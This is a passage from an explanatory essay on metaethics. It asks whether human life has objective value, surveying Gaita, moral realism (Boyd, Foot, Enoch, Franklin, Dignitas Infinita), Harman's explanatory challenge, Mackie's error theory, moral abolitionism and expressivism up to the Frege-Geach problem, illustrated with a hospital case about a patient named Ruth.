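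Richard Brandt objected that making our beliefs fit together doesn't make them any more likely to be true if they had no support to begin with. An aristocrat's low opinion of servants might fit perfectly with his principles about breeding. A defender of the method can answer that the aristocrat should test his views against rival theories and against what his servants say, and that no method lets us start from nothing. But Rawls left open whether everyone who followed the method would reach the same beliefs. If two people followed it fully and still disagreed about Ruth, Ana would have to say that one of them was wrong, and she couldn't use the method to find out which.

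### Trusting the firmer belief

G. E. Moore defended common sense against skeptics who relied on Hume's principles. If those principles implied that he didn't know the pencil in his hand existed, Moore concluded that they were false, because he was surer that he knew about the pencil than he was of the principles. Suppose an error theorist argues that only what science can detect is real, that science can't detect value, and that therefore nobody's life is precious. Ana could reply in the same way that Ruth's life is precious, so at least one of the premises is false. Both arguments are valid, and Moore's advice is to give up the least credible claim.

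Being sure of something may not be evidence for it. Moore could see the pencil, and he would probably have noticed if it hadn't been there. But if no life were precious in the sense Ana intends, people who loved one another would presumably feel just as sure that life was precious, especially if evolution gave them the feeling. Ana can answer that the error theorist's first premise, that only what science can detect is real, is no better supported, because no scientific instrument has detected that it is true. This weakens the error theorist's argument but does not show that her own confidence is reliable.

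Moore's strategy also doesn't directly help Ana against Ben, who agrees that Ruth's life is precious and denies only that this is an objective fact. To use it against him, Ana would have to be surer that the value is objective than she is of any premise in his arguments. But most people are much surer that nurses shouldn't let patients die to free up beds than they are of any theory about what makes this true.

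### Gaita and the nun

The Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita thinks love can show us that people are precious, without our needing to infer it from anything. At seventeen he worked on a psychiatric ward in Melbourne with patients the doctors considered incurable. Their friends and families had mostly stopped visiting, and many of the staff treated them brutally. A few devoted psychiatrists insisted on the patients' dignity, and Gaita agreed with them. Then a nun visited, and the way she talked to the patients, her expression and how she held herself made him realize that he and those psychiatrists had been condescending. They had sincerely said that the patients were their equals, but had not believed it in their hearts.

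Gaita says he can appeal only to the nun's love to explain why the patients deserve such treatment. He writes that "the purity of the love proved the reality of what it revealed" (quoted in Wynn, 2009, *The Moral Philosophy of Raimond Gaita and Some Questions of Method*). He accepts that this argument is circular, since he allows no independent justification of her attitude.

Wynn explains part of this by suggesting that Gaita learned from the nun that it was possible to treat the patients as equals. A single example is enough to show this, but it doesn't show that people ought to treat them as equals. Wynn thinks Gaita would call that a basic judgment that nobody can argue for further. In a later book, *Spiritual Traditions and the Virtues*, Wynn (2020) suggests a reason for refusing to base the patients' worth on some quality they have. If their worth depended on such a quality, we would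 have to check whether each patient had it, and some might not. Gewirth's argument had this problem with people who cannot act.

Christopher Hamilton (2007), in *Raimond Gaita on Saints, Love and Human Preciousness*, thinks the story has too little detail to support what Gaita concludes from it. Gaita doesn't tell us whether the nun washed or fed anyone, or tried to get them better care, and the patients might have preferred practical help to her kind of love. Hamilton also thinks seeing people as precious is only one way of seeing them truthfully. We could be moved by the nun and conclude that these patients are precious, without concluding that everyone is.

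Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, is the hardest case for Gaita. Gaita admits that it sounds sickly for anyone but a saint to call Eichmann precious, but he thinks Eichmann was owed a fair trial for his own sake. He explains this by claiming that the language of rights grew out of the love that saints have shown even to terrible criminals. Hamilton replies that Gaita gives no real argument for this history, and that such an argument would have to take account of natural law and Roman law. Hamilton is right that the trial alone doesn't prove Gaita's point, because someone could think Eichmann had a right to justice without finding him precious.

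Love can also mislead us. Gaita discusses a woman who puts up a monument to her dead dog and lights a candle in its memory every year. If she is sentimental, he thinks, that is a failure in her thinking, even if she has no false beliefs about dogs. So not all love shows us what its object is worth, and the argument has to depend on the purity of the nun's love. But it is hard to judge the nun's love pure and the dog owner's sentimental without already having some idea of what patients and dogs deserve.

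Cordner (2025), in *Raimond Gaita's Nun and Unconditional Love*, is more sympathetic but thinks that Gaita sometimes describes his own insight badly. He prefers "revealed" to "proved", which makes the insight sound like the conclusion of an argument. He also thinks "equals" is misleading, because it suggests that Gaita already knew what made him valuable and then discovered that the patients had it too. On Cordner's reading, the nun changed how Gaita understood everyone's value, including his own, which no longer seemed to depend on being able to work, make friends or achieve anything.

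Cordner compares this with what the psychologist Erich Fromm called mother's love, in which a child feels loved simply "because I am". Gaita thought parents' love for a vicious son could reveal his value only because saints had loved vicious people. Cordner sees no good reason to believe this and suspects that saintly love may depend on parental love.

Jeff McMahan read Gaita as saying that our caring gives people their moral status, which would put Gaita on Ben's side of the Euthyphro test. Cordner rejects this reading, but he also denies that moral status comes from a person's objective features. He thinks a child who feels loved "because I am" experiences his value as something his mother's love affirms but does not create. Ben could accept this account of the child's experience and still say that the child had no value before anyone cared. If Ana is right, the patients were precious before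 the nun came in, even though nobody on the ward could see it.

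## Moral realism: human life has value whether or not anyone values it

Moral realists who agree with Ana that the patients on Gaita's ward mattered all along still have to explain what made this true. Naturalists look to facts about what human beings need and what makes their lives go well. Non-naturalists think the patients' value was a further truth that no description of their needs could capture. Many religious people would say the patients mattered because God made them in his image.

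### What makes the claim true

Naturalists think we can investigate moral facts much as we investigate health. No single measurement defines health, but a strong heart, sound sleep and a good appetite tend to go together, and a doctor can be wrong about whether a patient is healthy. Richard Boyd described goodness in a similar way in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988). People need friendship, shared work and some control over their own lives, among other things. These goods tend to support one another, especially where people respect each other and have access to education. For Boyd, goodness is this cluster of goods together with whatever keeps it stable. Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and others became known as the Cornell realists.

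If Boyd is right, it is good that Ruth gets her treatment, whatever Otto thinks. But Cornell realists accept that a person can recognize a moral fact without caring about it, so Otto could agree and still leave to watch the match.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot tried to explain what is wrong with Otto by arguing that we judge living things by what their kind of life requires. An oak with shallow roots is defective, and so is a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't help it hunt. Human beings depend on one another's promises and on care when they are ill, so a person who is indifferent to the sick has a defect too, however content he is. One difficulty is that distrust of strangers might be as typical of human beings as kindness to neighbors. Foot could answer that she means what people need to live well, not how most of them behave. Another difficulty is that her theory is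 mainly about Otto. Ana would say that his indifference is a defect because Ruth matters, not the other way around.

Non-naturalists think truths about value are not facts about needs, nature or anything else that science studies. David Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) is the fullest recent defense of this view. His examples of such truths are that we should care about our own future well-being and that we should not humiliate other people. Russ Shafer-Landau defended a similar position in *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003). Derek Parfit agreed that there are such truths, but he thought they were like truths of mathematics, which can hold without describing any special objects in the world. Enoch thinks truths about value describe something as real as anything else.

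The religious answer is harder to classify. In *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith explains that people can lose one kind of dignity by behaving badly, but not their "ontological" dignity, which they have just by being human. This dignity is not granted by other people and is "prior to any recognition". Ana could agree with all of this. But the Dicastery also writes that God bestows this dignity, and that people have it because God wills, creates and loves them.

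If the patients were precious because God loved them, their value fails the Euthyphro test, just as value from a god's command would. If God loved them because they were precious, their value passes, but something about the patients themselves made them precious. God could still have made them that way, just as a smith makes a knife sharp, but the knife cuts because of its edge, not because of who made it. The philosopher Robert Adams suggested a third answer, that things are good because they resemble God. Resemblance doesn't depend on anyone's attitude, so this value would be objective.

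The Dicastery holds that reason alone can recognize human dignity. Dignity could still come from God, because people can recognize a property without knowing its source. For example, a person can feel that a stone is warm without knowing that the sun heated it.

### Franklin's worked-out case

James Franklin largely agrees with the account of dignity in *Dignitas Infinita*. But in *Dignitas infinita and the Worth of Persons*, a 2024 talk, he objects that the declaration's wording sometimes suggests that God confers dignity by loving people. He thinks that neither God nor society confers it. If a random process had produced human beings without God, he argues, we would have exactly the same worth, because our worth depends on what we are like and not on where we came from. He says the same about the Incarnation, the Christian belief that God became human. Perhaps the Incarnation gave human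 beings their dignity, or perhaps they already had the dignity that made them suitable for it, while crocodiles, in Franklin's example, were not.

Franklin's own theory, in *The Worth of Persons* (2022), starts from the idea that the death of a human being is a tragedy, while the explosion of a lifeless galaxy is only a firework. The galaxy is far larger, so size can't be what matters. Franklin thinks the difference lies in properties that human beings have and galaxies lack: consciousness, rationality, the ability to act for reasons, emotions and love, and individuality. On his account, worth supervenes on these properties, and anything that has them necessarily has worth. In a summary for his publisher, Encounter Books, he compares this to a trial, where it is the evidence, not the jurors' decision, that can make it reasonable to find a defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt.

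The contrast with the galaxy does not support Ana's view over Ben's, because Ben also thinks that a death is a tragedy and an exploding galaxy is not. An expressivist would say that the contrast reflects how people who care about one another feel. Franklin also needs the claim that the death would still be a tragedy if nobody felt that way, and the galaxy example will not persuade someone who denies that.

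Franklin looks for the properties that make people matter by asking which ones it would be a tragedy to lose, as the bioethicist Bernadette Tobin explained in *Why people matter* (2022), her speech at the book's launch. Losing one's reason is a tragedy, for example, but changing color is not. However, going blind can also be a tragedy, and blind people are worth no less than anyone else. So the test seems to pick out what is good for people to have, which need not be what makes them matter.

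On his theory, Maria von Herbert's worth had not changed when she wrote to Kant that she felt superfluous, because she could still think, love and act for reasons. Franklin allows that causes such as childhood deprivation can lead people into mistakes like hating themselves.

People who seem to lack some of these properties are a harder case for Franklin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains that philosophers have long used people with severe cognitive disabilities to test theories that base worth on such properties. If worth depends on reasoning, someone who cannot reason seems to have less of it. Franklin answers that people with dementia still have these properties as human beings but can't exercise them, which is why their condition is a tragedy. The Dicastery gives much the same answer about unborn children and unconscious people,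 and so does an essay on the basis of human dignity published by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government.

The answer is plausible for someone who is asleep or under anesthetic, because her brain still has everything it needs for thinking. It is less plausible for Karen Ann Quinlan, who never regained consciousness, and least of all for a baby born without most of its brain. To say that this baby is rational but can't exercise its rationality seems to mean only that human beings are normally rational. If so, the baby's worth depends on what other human beings are like, and Franklin has to explain why that should matter. He could reply that a baby who will never think has suffered a terrible misfortune, whereas a fish that will never think has not. But we regard it as a misfortune partly because we already think the baby matters.

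Suppose next that a chimpanzee, after some treatment, could reason, joke and make plans as well as we can. According to Franklin, any being with the right properties has standing, so this chimpanzee would have it. The Dicastery writes that the only requirement for human dignity is to belong to the human species, though it adds that other creatures have a value of their own. It can therefore include the baby easily but has trouble explaining why the chimpanzee's abilities would not give it the same standing. Franklin can easily include the chimpanzee but has trouble including the baby. He could include both by also counting beings whose kind normally has the right properties, but he would then have two bases for worth, and he has argued mainly for one.

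Franklin also holds that human beings have equal worth, although some people reason better than others. John Rawls suggested that this could work like a circle, where some points are closer to the center than others but all are equally inside. In the same way, everyone with at least a certain capacity for reasoning could count equally. Where the circle is drawn then matters a great deal, because Franklin thinks that some animals have the same properties to a lesser degree. He mentions Peter Singer's question of whether to save one child or 200 pigs from a burning building. Singer thinks that some finite number of pigs would outweigh a child, though perhaps not 200. If such a number exists, a person's worth differs from a pig's in amount, not in kind.

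### Whether value could be a natural fact

G. E. Moore thought that naturalism rested on a mistake. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers the suggestion that "good" means "what we desire to desire". His reply, now called the open question argument, has four steps:

1. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then asking whether what we desire to desire is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.
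2. It isn't like that. We understand perfectly well what someone who doubts it is doubting.
3. The same is true of every other definition, such as "pleasant" or "helps people survive".
4. So goodness is none of these things. It is a simple property, and nobody can define it.

By the same reasoning, "precious" can't mean "conscious and able to suffer", because Otto knows that Ruth is both and can still wonder whether her life is precious.

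Moore tested only a few definitions, so the third step is partly a prediction. A correct definition can also be hard to recognize. Someone who has used the word "circle" all her life may need a moment to see that it means a line whose points are all equally far from a center.

The more important objection concerns the last step. In 1700, whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen was an open question even to people who knew what "water" meant, but it was made of them anyway. Cornell realists can therefore accept everything Moore says about the word "good" and still think that goodness is Boyd's cluster of goods. Moore compared goodness to yellow, which he said is not the same as the light vibrations that accompany it, because people knew about yellow before they knew about vibrations. The same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that water is not made of hydrogen and oxygen.

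Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons revived Moore's worry in 1991 by imagining a planet they called Moral Twin Earth. Boyd thinks that a word like "good" refers to whatever natural property regulates how people use it, as "water" refers to the stuff in our rivers. If people on another planet use "water" for a different liquid that fills their rivers, they aren't disagreeing with us. Suppose that a different natural property also regulates their word "good", so that they call it good to let Ruth die and free her bed. It seems obvious that they disagree with us about what to do with her. But if Boyd is right, "good" has a different meaning in each language, and both sides may be right.

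Boyd accepted that both communities would be talking about something real. Timothy Williamson agrees in *Good as Usual* (2025), the book that Clarke-Doane criticizes. Williamson argues that two groups can each state truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, even if they are not contradicting each other. That may preserve the claim that moral truths are objective, but it doesn't help Ana much. She wants to say that people who would let Ruth die are mistaken, not that they are right about a different property.

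### Whether moral facts explain anything

Gilbert Harman's challenge applies to every kind of realism. In *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), he considers the principle that it is always better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse. It seems right when a doctor in an emergency room can save either five accident victims or one. It seems wrong when the doctor could save five patients only by cutting up a healthy man, who came in for tests, for his organs. When we reject the principle because of the second case, we are only comparing it with our own feelings about imagined cases. Harman asks whether anything outside us could be evidence for the principle.

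He compares two observers. A physicist sees a trail of vapor in a cloud chamber, which makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." A passer-by sees children pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire, and thinks at once that this is wrong. To explain the physicist's thought, we need to suppose there was a proton. To explain the passer-by's thought, we need to suppose the children were burning the cat and that she has certain moral principles, probably from her upbringing. It makes no difference to the explanation whether burning the cat really was wrong. Even if the children did it *because* it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong is what moved them.

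Harman adds that mathematics is better supported by evidence than morality. Nobody can see the number twelve, but physicists use numbers to explain what they do see, which gives them indirect evidence for numbers.

If we have evidence only for things that help explain our observations, we have no evidence for moral facts. Harman himself thinks this condition is too strict. Claims about the average American never explain what any particular American does, but we can have evidence for them because they are really claims about many individual Americans. Naturalists can make the same reply, because they think moral facts consist of facts we can observe.

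Nicholas Sturgeon rejected a different premise, that moral facts explain nothing. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), he reasoned that if a fact is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened without it. But Hitler would surely not have ordered the extermination of the Jews if he had not been morally depraved, because he would have had to be a different sort of man. The American movement against slavery would probably have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad, since there would have been less suffering for people to oppose. And if the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would not have been burning a cat, so the passer-by would not have thought they were doing wrong.

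Harman might instead be asking what the passer-by would have thought if the children had done exactly what they did, but it had not been wrong. The passer-by would still have thought it was wrong. Sturgeon replies that the physicist is in the same position. If her theory were completely mistaken and vapor trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have looked at the trail and thought she had seen a proton. So moral facts and protons either both pass the test or both fail it.

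This is a good reply to someone who claims that ethics faces a special problem, but it does not show that there are any moral facts. Sturgeon assumes that there are some before he applies the test, and almost any belief passes if we first make the same kind of assumption about it. A seventeenth-century witch-hunter could argue that if a woman had not been a witch, she would not have had the Devil's mark on her skin, and he would not have accused her.

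A second doubt is that Hitler's racism, paranoia and vanity already explain his orders, so calling him depraved adds nothing. Naturalists can answer with an example that the philosopher Hilary Putnam used for another purpose. A square peg won't go through a round hole that is only as wide as one of the peg's sides. We could explain this by tracing the peg's atoms, but its shape is still a good explanation, even though the shape is nothing over and above how the atoms are arranged. Depravity could explain Hitler's orders in the same way if it consisted of traits like his. Enoch can't give this answer because he thinks moral facts are something more than natural ones. He looks for a reason to believe in them that has nothing to do with explaining observations.

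### Whether we need objective reasons to decide what to do

Enoch compares moral truths with electrons. Physicists believe in electrons because they can't do without them in explaining the world. He thinks that we can't do without objective reasons in deciding what to do. Alex Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. If we can't avoid engaging in some project, and the project needs a certain thing to exist, we are justified in believing that it exists.
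2. We can't avoid deliberating about what to do.
3. Deliberation needs truths about what we have reason to do that don't consist of natural facts.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

Enoch supports the third premise by describing what it is like to deliberate. A student who can't decide between law and philosophy feels that there is a right answer, or at least a better one, and that she is trying to find it, rather than taking one of many identical boxes of cereal from a shelf.

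Worsnip accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that the comparison with electrons supports the first premise. When physicists infer that electrons exist because electrons best explain what they see, the inference is part of explaining the world, and they couldn't explain anything without inferences like it. But the student deciding on a career never infers that, because she needs objective reasons, they must exist. Only a philosopher thinking about her makes that inference, and doing philosophy is optional.

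Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett object that the first premise lets our need for a belief justify it, when a good reason to believe something should bear on whether it is true. Mikayla Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to meet their objection by connecting deliberation to the search for truth. Someone who wants to know where to buy lion's mane mushrooms near her home may have to decide how to get to the farmer's market and how to get around a car accident on the way. Kelley argues that creatures like us can't find things out without deciding what to do, so if deciding requires a belief in objective reasons, finding out the truth does too.

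Her repair helps only if the third premise is true, and James Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, argues that it is false. In his example, he is driving to Scotland on Christmas Day and knows that only gas stations will be open, so he decides to make chicken sandwiches. He can do this well or badly, because he wants a decent lunch and only some plans will get him one. His wants set the standard, and he needs no truth about what he ought to want. Lenman calls deciding by such standards "schmeliberation" and says that it feels exactly like deliberation. He thinks that if critics convinced Enoch there were no objective reasons, Enoch would go on making decisions much as before, because he would still care about the same things.

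Enoch answers that when we deliberate, we know that our desires are merely our desires. A person could have had different ones, and that seems to make her whole life depend on an accident. Lenman replies that a person's desires are not arbitrary like a sudden urge to switch on a radio, because she can examine each of them in the light of all the others, including her hopes for the kind of person she wants to be. He admits that nothing outside her desires supports them as a whole, but he doesn't think that anything needs to. If deliberating feels the same either way, it is hard to see how a feeling could settle this.

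Even if Enoch's argument succeeds, it does not show that human life is precious. Kelley points out that deliberation commits us only to the existence of some objective reasons. We could decide what to do without believing that a friend's pain is a reason to help him. Otto might accept the whole argument and think that his only objective reasons concern football.

Enoch's other main argument is about morality in particular. If two friends want to spend the afternoon differently, neither should insist on his own preference just because it is his, and they should look for a compromise. But if one of them wants to hurt a dog, the other need not compromise. Enoch concludes that moral disagreements are not conflicts of preference. By the same reasoning, Ana should not agree to give Ruth half her medicine. Andrew Sepielli, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that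 treating people impartially means that everyone matters, not that all their preferences do. We might ignore the wish to hurt a dog because it is offensive. Ben can take the same view of Otto's indifference without thinking there is an objective fact about Ruth.

### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

J. L. Mackie thought that objective values would be very strange, since they would give everyone reasons to act, whatever they wanted. Terence Cuneo answered in *The Normative Web* (2007) that reasons for belief are just as strange. Suppose Ruth's X-ray clearly shows pneumonia. Her doctor, Otto, would rather not know, because treating her would make him miss a match. He still has a reason to believe that she has pneumonia, whatever he would prefer. If such reasons for belief exist, then strangeness of this kind is no argument against moral reasons. Philosophers call this a "companions in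 guilt" argument, because it defends morality by pointing to something we accept that has the same supposed fault.

An error theorist can deny that the two are alike. Jonas Olson thinks that calling the X-ray a reason to believe in pneumonia only means that it makes pneumonia likely. On his view, that is an ordinary fact, and it doesn't bind Otto, just as the rules of chess don't bind someone who isn't playing. A realist will reply that this account is incomplete, because if Otto looks at the X-ray and concludes that Ruth is perfectly healthy, he has reasoned badly and not just declined to play a game.

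Bart Streumer more boldly denies that there are any reasons at all, for belief or for action. This seems to imply that nobody has any reason to believe his theory, and he argues that nobody can fully believe it. This may put him in an odd position, but it doesn't show that he is wrong, though his opponents often treat it as a refutation. A conclusion that follows from true premises is true whether or not anyone has a reason to accept it. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) similarly concludes that the argument from reasons for belief does little to persuade people who already doubt that any reasons hold regardless of our wishes.

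For everyone else, the argument weakens one objection to realism, because most people are sure that Otto ought to believe the X-ray. But it does not give Ana positive evidence that there is a moral fact about Ruth. Reasons for belief guide us toward the truth, and it is less clear what reasons to save a life would guide us toward.

### Why exact duplicates must have the same value

Supervenience implies that if Ruth had an exact duplicate in the next bed, the two women's lives would be equally valuable. In 1971 Simon Blackburn asked realists to explain why. He argued that the meanings of words don't settle whether the life of someone exactly like Ruth is valuable. So we can conceive of a world in which both women's lives are valuable and a world in which neither is, but not a world in which only one is. If value is a property separate from all their other properties, it is mysterious why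 one duplicate's life could never have it without the other's.

Blackburn thinks expressivists have an easy explanation. People use moral language to guide their choices by the features of things. Someone who admired one woman and despised her exact duplicate could give no reason for the difference, and nobody could learn from him how to choose.

Naturalists also have an answer. If being precious consists in having certain needs and capacities, two people with the same needs and capacities can't differ in whether they are precious. In the same way, two glasses that both contain H2O can't differ in whether they contain water, because water is H2O. Naturalists still have to show that value is a natural property, which Moore questioned.

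Non-naturalists need a further explanation of why exact duplicates can't differ in value. Enoch compares moral principles to laws. If a country gives the vote to every citizen over eighteen, two citizens of the same age can't differ in whether they may vote, because the law is general. Basic moral principles are general too, but they apply in every possible world, not just in one country. If one of them is that conscious beings who want to live are precious, it applies to both Ruth and her duplicate.

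This explains why the two women can't differ within a single world, but not why the same principles have to hold in every world, when laws vary so much between countries. Shafer-Landau thinks that every explanation has to stop somewhere and that basic moral principles may simply be necessary. McPherson counts this against non-naturalism, because we generally expect that two separate things could vary independently, and a theory that rules this out without an explanation is less plausible. In 2014 Cuneo and Shafer-Landau proposed that some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to slaughter people for fun, follow from the concepts involved. That would make the necessity less mysterious, but Otto seems to have the concept of wrongness and still asks why he should care.

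Religious realists can say that God's nature is the same in every possible world and that value depends on it. The question then becomes why God's nature could not have been different. Franklin thinks we know what consciousness and rationality are because we are conscious and rational ourselves, and that we can know worth depends on them because the connection is so intimate. This explains how we know about the connection but not why it has to hold.

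The expressivist's explanation is not complete either. It shows why admiring one woman and despising her duplicate would be useless, but people hold plenty of useless attitudes. Treating the two differently seems worse than useless because it suggests that a person has not understood what it is to value someone, and expressivists need to explain why.

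## Anti-realism: error, attitude and convention

Ben doesn't believe in objective facts about value, but he still tells Ruth's daughter that her mother's life is precious. Anti-realists disagree about whether he is saying something untrue, expressing how he feels or applying the rules of his society.

### Mackie's argument from strangeness

An error theorist would say that Ben's words, taken in their ordinary sense, are untrue. J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, had two arguments against objective values. One starts from moral disagreement. The other, which philosophers call the argument from queerness, starts from how strange objective values would be:

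1. People who call Ruth's life precious mean that its value gives everyone a reason to protect her, whatever they happen to want.
2. Nothing else we know of gives people reasons in this way, and we would need some special sense to detect it.
3. We should not believe in something so unlike everything else we know unless we need it to explain something.
4. So we should not believe that anyone's life has this kind of value.

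Mackie wrote that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* quotes. But strangeness alone does not make something unbelievable. *The Argument from Queerness* points out that Mackie's supporters believe in quarks and black holes, which are strange too. Physicists have a place for these in their account of the world, but Mackie thought objective values had none.

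Some philosophers reject the first premise. Naturalists like Boyd think Otto could recognize that saving Ruth is good without having any reason to care. John McDowell compared values to colors. Perhaps a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in good light, and a life is precious if competent judges would value it in favorable conditions. Values would then be no stranger than colors. But this account needs a definition of a competent judge. If competent judges are those who recognize that lives are precious, the account is circular. If they are people with certain feelings, Ruth's value depends on those feelings, which is not what Ana meant.

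Mackie also found it strange that knowing about an objective value should make a person want to act on it. A realist can reply that the judgment moves the person, and the value itself doesn't have to. Suppose Ana judges correctly that Ruth's life is precious and stays late to look after her. Ana would still stay late if Ruth's life were not precious but everything seemed the same to Ana. So her judgment moves her, and there is nothing strange about that. But many philosophers think only desires move us by themselves, which would make Ana's judgment look more like an attitude than a belief. Naturalists like Boyd avoid this problem because they deny that moral judgments always move people.

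Cuneo replied to the second premise that reasons for belief also hold whatever we want. Others reply that we know some truths of logic without any special sense, though nobody can see or touch them. *The Argument from Queerness* raises two doubts about these replies. Logic may tell people only how to fit their beliefs and plans together, not what to aim at. And even if some reasons bind everyone, reasons to protect Ruth may not be among them. Otto could be fully consistent and still let her die. The replies may therefore show that Mackie's second premise is too sweeping without showing that anyone's life is precious.

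Enoch rejects the third premise because he thinks we need objective reasons to make decisions, not to explain what we observe. Mackie's argument threatens Enoch's kind of realism most. It does much less damage to naturalism, but only because naturalists have given up the idea that moral facts give everyone reasons, and Mackie would say they are therefore no longer talking about morality.

### What an error theorist should do with moral talk

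An error theorist can still accept that Ruth values her life, that her daughter loves her, that the hospital forbids its staff to let her die, and that antibiotics are a good way to keep her alive. These claims can be true because they depend on people's purposes and institutions. The error theorist also doesn't have to think it is morally permissible to let Ruth die, because "permissible" is a moral word too, and on this view nothing is objectively permissible either. But the error theorist can't truly say that Otto has overlooked something about Ruth's worth.

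In an interview with Veit (2026), *How to abolish morality?*, Ethan Moore, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, used a cake to explain the supposed error. If one person enjoys a cake and another doesn't, neither has failed to detect a property of the cake. But if a man won't give to charity because he doesn't feel like it, people still insist that he should, and tell him that he ought to care. Error theorists think these people mistake their own valuing for a feature of the world.

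Moore works on the "now what" problem, which is what to do with moral talk if error theory is true. An error theorist can't treat this as a question about what we morally ought to do, so she has to ask what would best serve people's own goals. One of Moore's 2026 papers is titled "The Prudential 'Now What?' Problem".

People could keep their moral beliefs and not think about the error. A nurse could believe in moral facts on the ward and reject them in a philosophy seminar. Many people hold conflicting beliefs, but doing so on purpose is harder, because the nurse would have to avoid remembering why she rejected moral facts.

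Richard Joyce suggested in *The Myth of Morality* (2001) that we could treat morality as a useful fiction. Suppose a nurse who accepts error theory is tempted at four in the morning to skip checking on Ruth. She may not go if she weighs the advantages, but she will probably go if she tells herself that she simply must, although in a calmer moment she would admit that there is nothing she must do regardless of what she wants. But even when she is tired, she can remember that the rule is a pretense. The University of Edinburgh's *Ethan Moore* page lists a forthcoming paper by Moore called "Why Error Theorists Don't Need Moral Commitment Devices".

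Moore himself wants to abolish moral talk. He thinks it does social harm and gets in the way of many of our goals, and that this might be true even if error theory is false. Earlier abolitionists, such as Richard Garner and Ian Hinckfuss, thought that moral language makes conflicts harder to settle. If a family calls Ruth's doctors murderers for proposing to stop a treatment, the two sides will find it very hard to compromise. An abolitionist would ask everyone to say what they want and fear. Instead of "Ruth's life is precious", she might say, "Ruth is frightened and wants to live, and I couldn't bear to let her die."

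Moore accepts that moral beliefs also restrain people. It is hard to imagine the movement against slavery without the claim that slavery was wrong, although slaveholders made moral claims too. Whether we would be better off without such claims is a question about cause and effect, and nobody has observed a whole society giving them up. Moral abolitionists disagree about tactics. Garner wanted to persuade other people to give up morality, while *Nonassertive Moral Abolitionism* recommends that error theorists stop moralizing but keep quiet about it.

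James Lenman thinks that all these proposals rest on a mistake. In *Ethics without errors* (2014), he objects that abolishing moral talk would leave the practical questions in place. Two patients would still need the last bed, and the staff would still have to decide who gets it. Anyone who gave up the word "ought" would soon need another word for the same job. Lenman thinks moral talk mainly expresses commitments that people share and helps them live together, so it never needed objective values. Simon Blackburn gave Mackie much the same answer in a 2002 interview, *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy*: "The talk is okay, it is the philosopher who is wrong."

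### Expressivism from Ayer to Gibbard

If Blackburn is right, Ben makes no error when he tells Ruth's daughter that her mother's life is precious, because he is expressing an attitude, not trying to report an objective fact. Expressivists have disagreed about what kind of attitude it is and what else he is doing.

If moral words work like a tone of voice, as Ayer suggested, it is hard to see how Ben and Otto disagree, since a man who cheers doesn't contradict a man who boos. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), Charles Stevenson answered that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. Two friends who want to eat together may agree about the food and prices at two restaurants but want to go to different ones, so they can't both have their way. Stevenson thought that people also use moral words to influence the listener. "Ruth's life is precious" means roughly "I value Ruth's life; do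 so as well." Ben can support this with facts, for example that Ruth is afraid. But Stevenson counted anything that might change Otto's attitude as a reason, which makes it hard to distinguish a good argument from effective propaganda.

R. M. Hare tried to give logic a larger role in moral argument. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he treated moral sentences as prescriptions, which guide action as commands do but apply to everyone in the same position. If Otto says that it is all right to let Ruth die, he must accept that it would be all right for others to let him die if he were exactly like her. Most people can't accept this when they imagine it properly. Hare admitted that a fanatic could. A Nazi might sincerely want others to kill him if he turned out to be Jewish. On Hare's theory, this man has made no logical mistake, so the argument works against Otto only if he cares enough about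 his own life.

Allan Gibbard's version, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), is about accepting norms, which are rules for how to act and feel. He thinks human beings evolved to discuss norms because it helped them cooperate. In his later work, thinking that one ought to save Ruth is close to planning to save her. This makes moral thinking more than a passing feeling, since people can check whether their plans are consistent.

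### The Frege-Geach problem

In the 1960s, Peter Geach and John Searle independently raised an objection to all such theories. Philosophers call it the Frege-Geach problem because Geach credited the logician Gottlob Frege with the idea behind it. It concerns simple arguments like this one:

- If Ruth's life is precious, she must be rescued.
- Ruth's life is precious.
- Therefore, she must be rescued.

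The argument is obviously valid. An expressivist can say that the second line expresses how much the speaker values Ruth's life. But Otto could accept the first line without valuing her life, so "precious" doesn't express anyone's valuing there. If the word means something different in each line, the argument is invalid for the same reason as "If Ruth is at the bank, her feet are wet; Ruth is at the bank; therefore, her feet are wet", where the first "bank" means a riverbank and the second means a place that keeps money.

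Hare answered that everyone has to explain how words work in longer sentences. Someone who says "Ruth is not asleep" isn't saying that she is asleep, but "asleep" still has its usual meaning, because "not" changes the meaning of the whole sentence in a regular way. Schroeder (2008) explains in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that Hare described what expressivists had to do but did not do it. They need an account of "if", "not", "or" and every similar word that works for attitudes and still makes the right arguments valid.

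Blackburn offered such an account of "if" in *Spreading the Word* (1984). Someone who accepts the first line disapproves of valuing Ruth's life without favoring her rescue. If they also value Ruth's life but refuse to draw the conclusion, they have the combination of attitudes they disapprove of. Blackburn called this a "fractured sensibility". To repair it, they must accept the conclusion or give up one of the premises.

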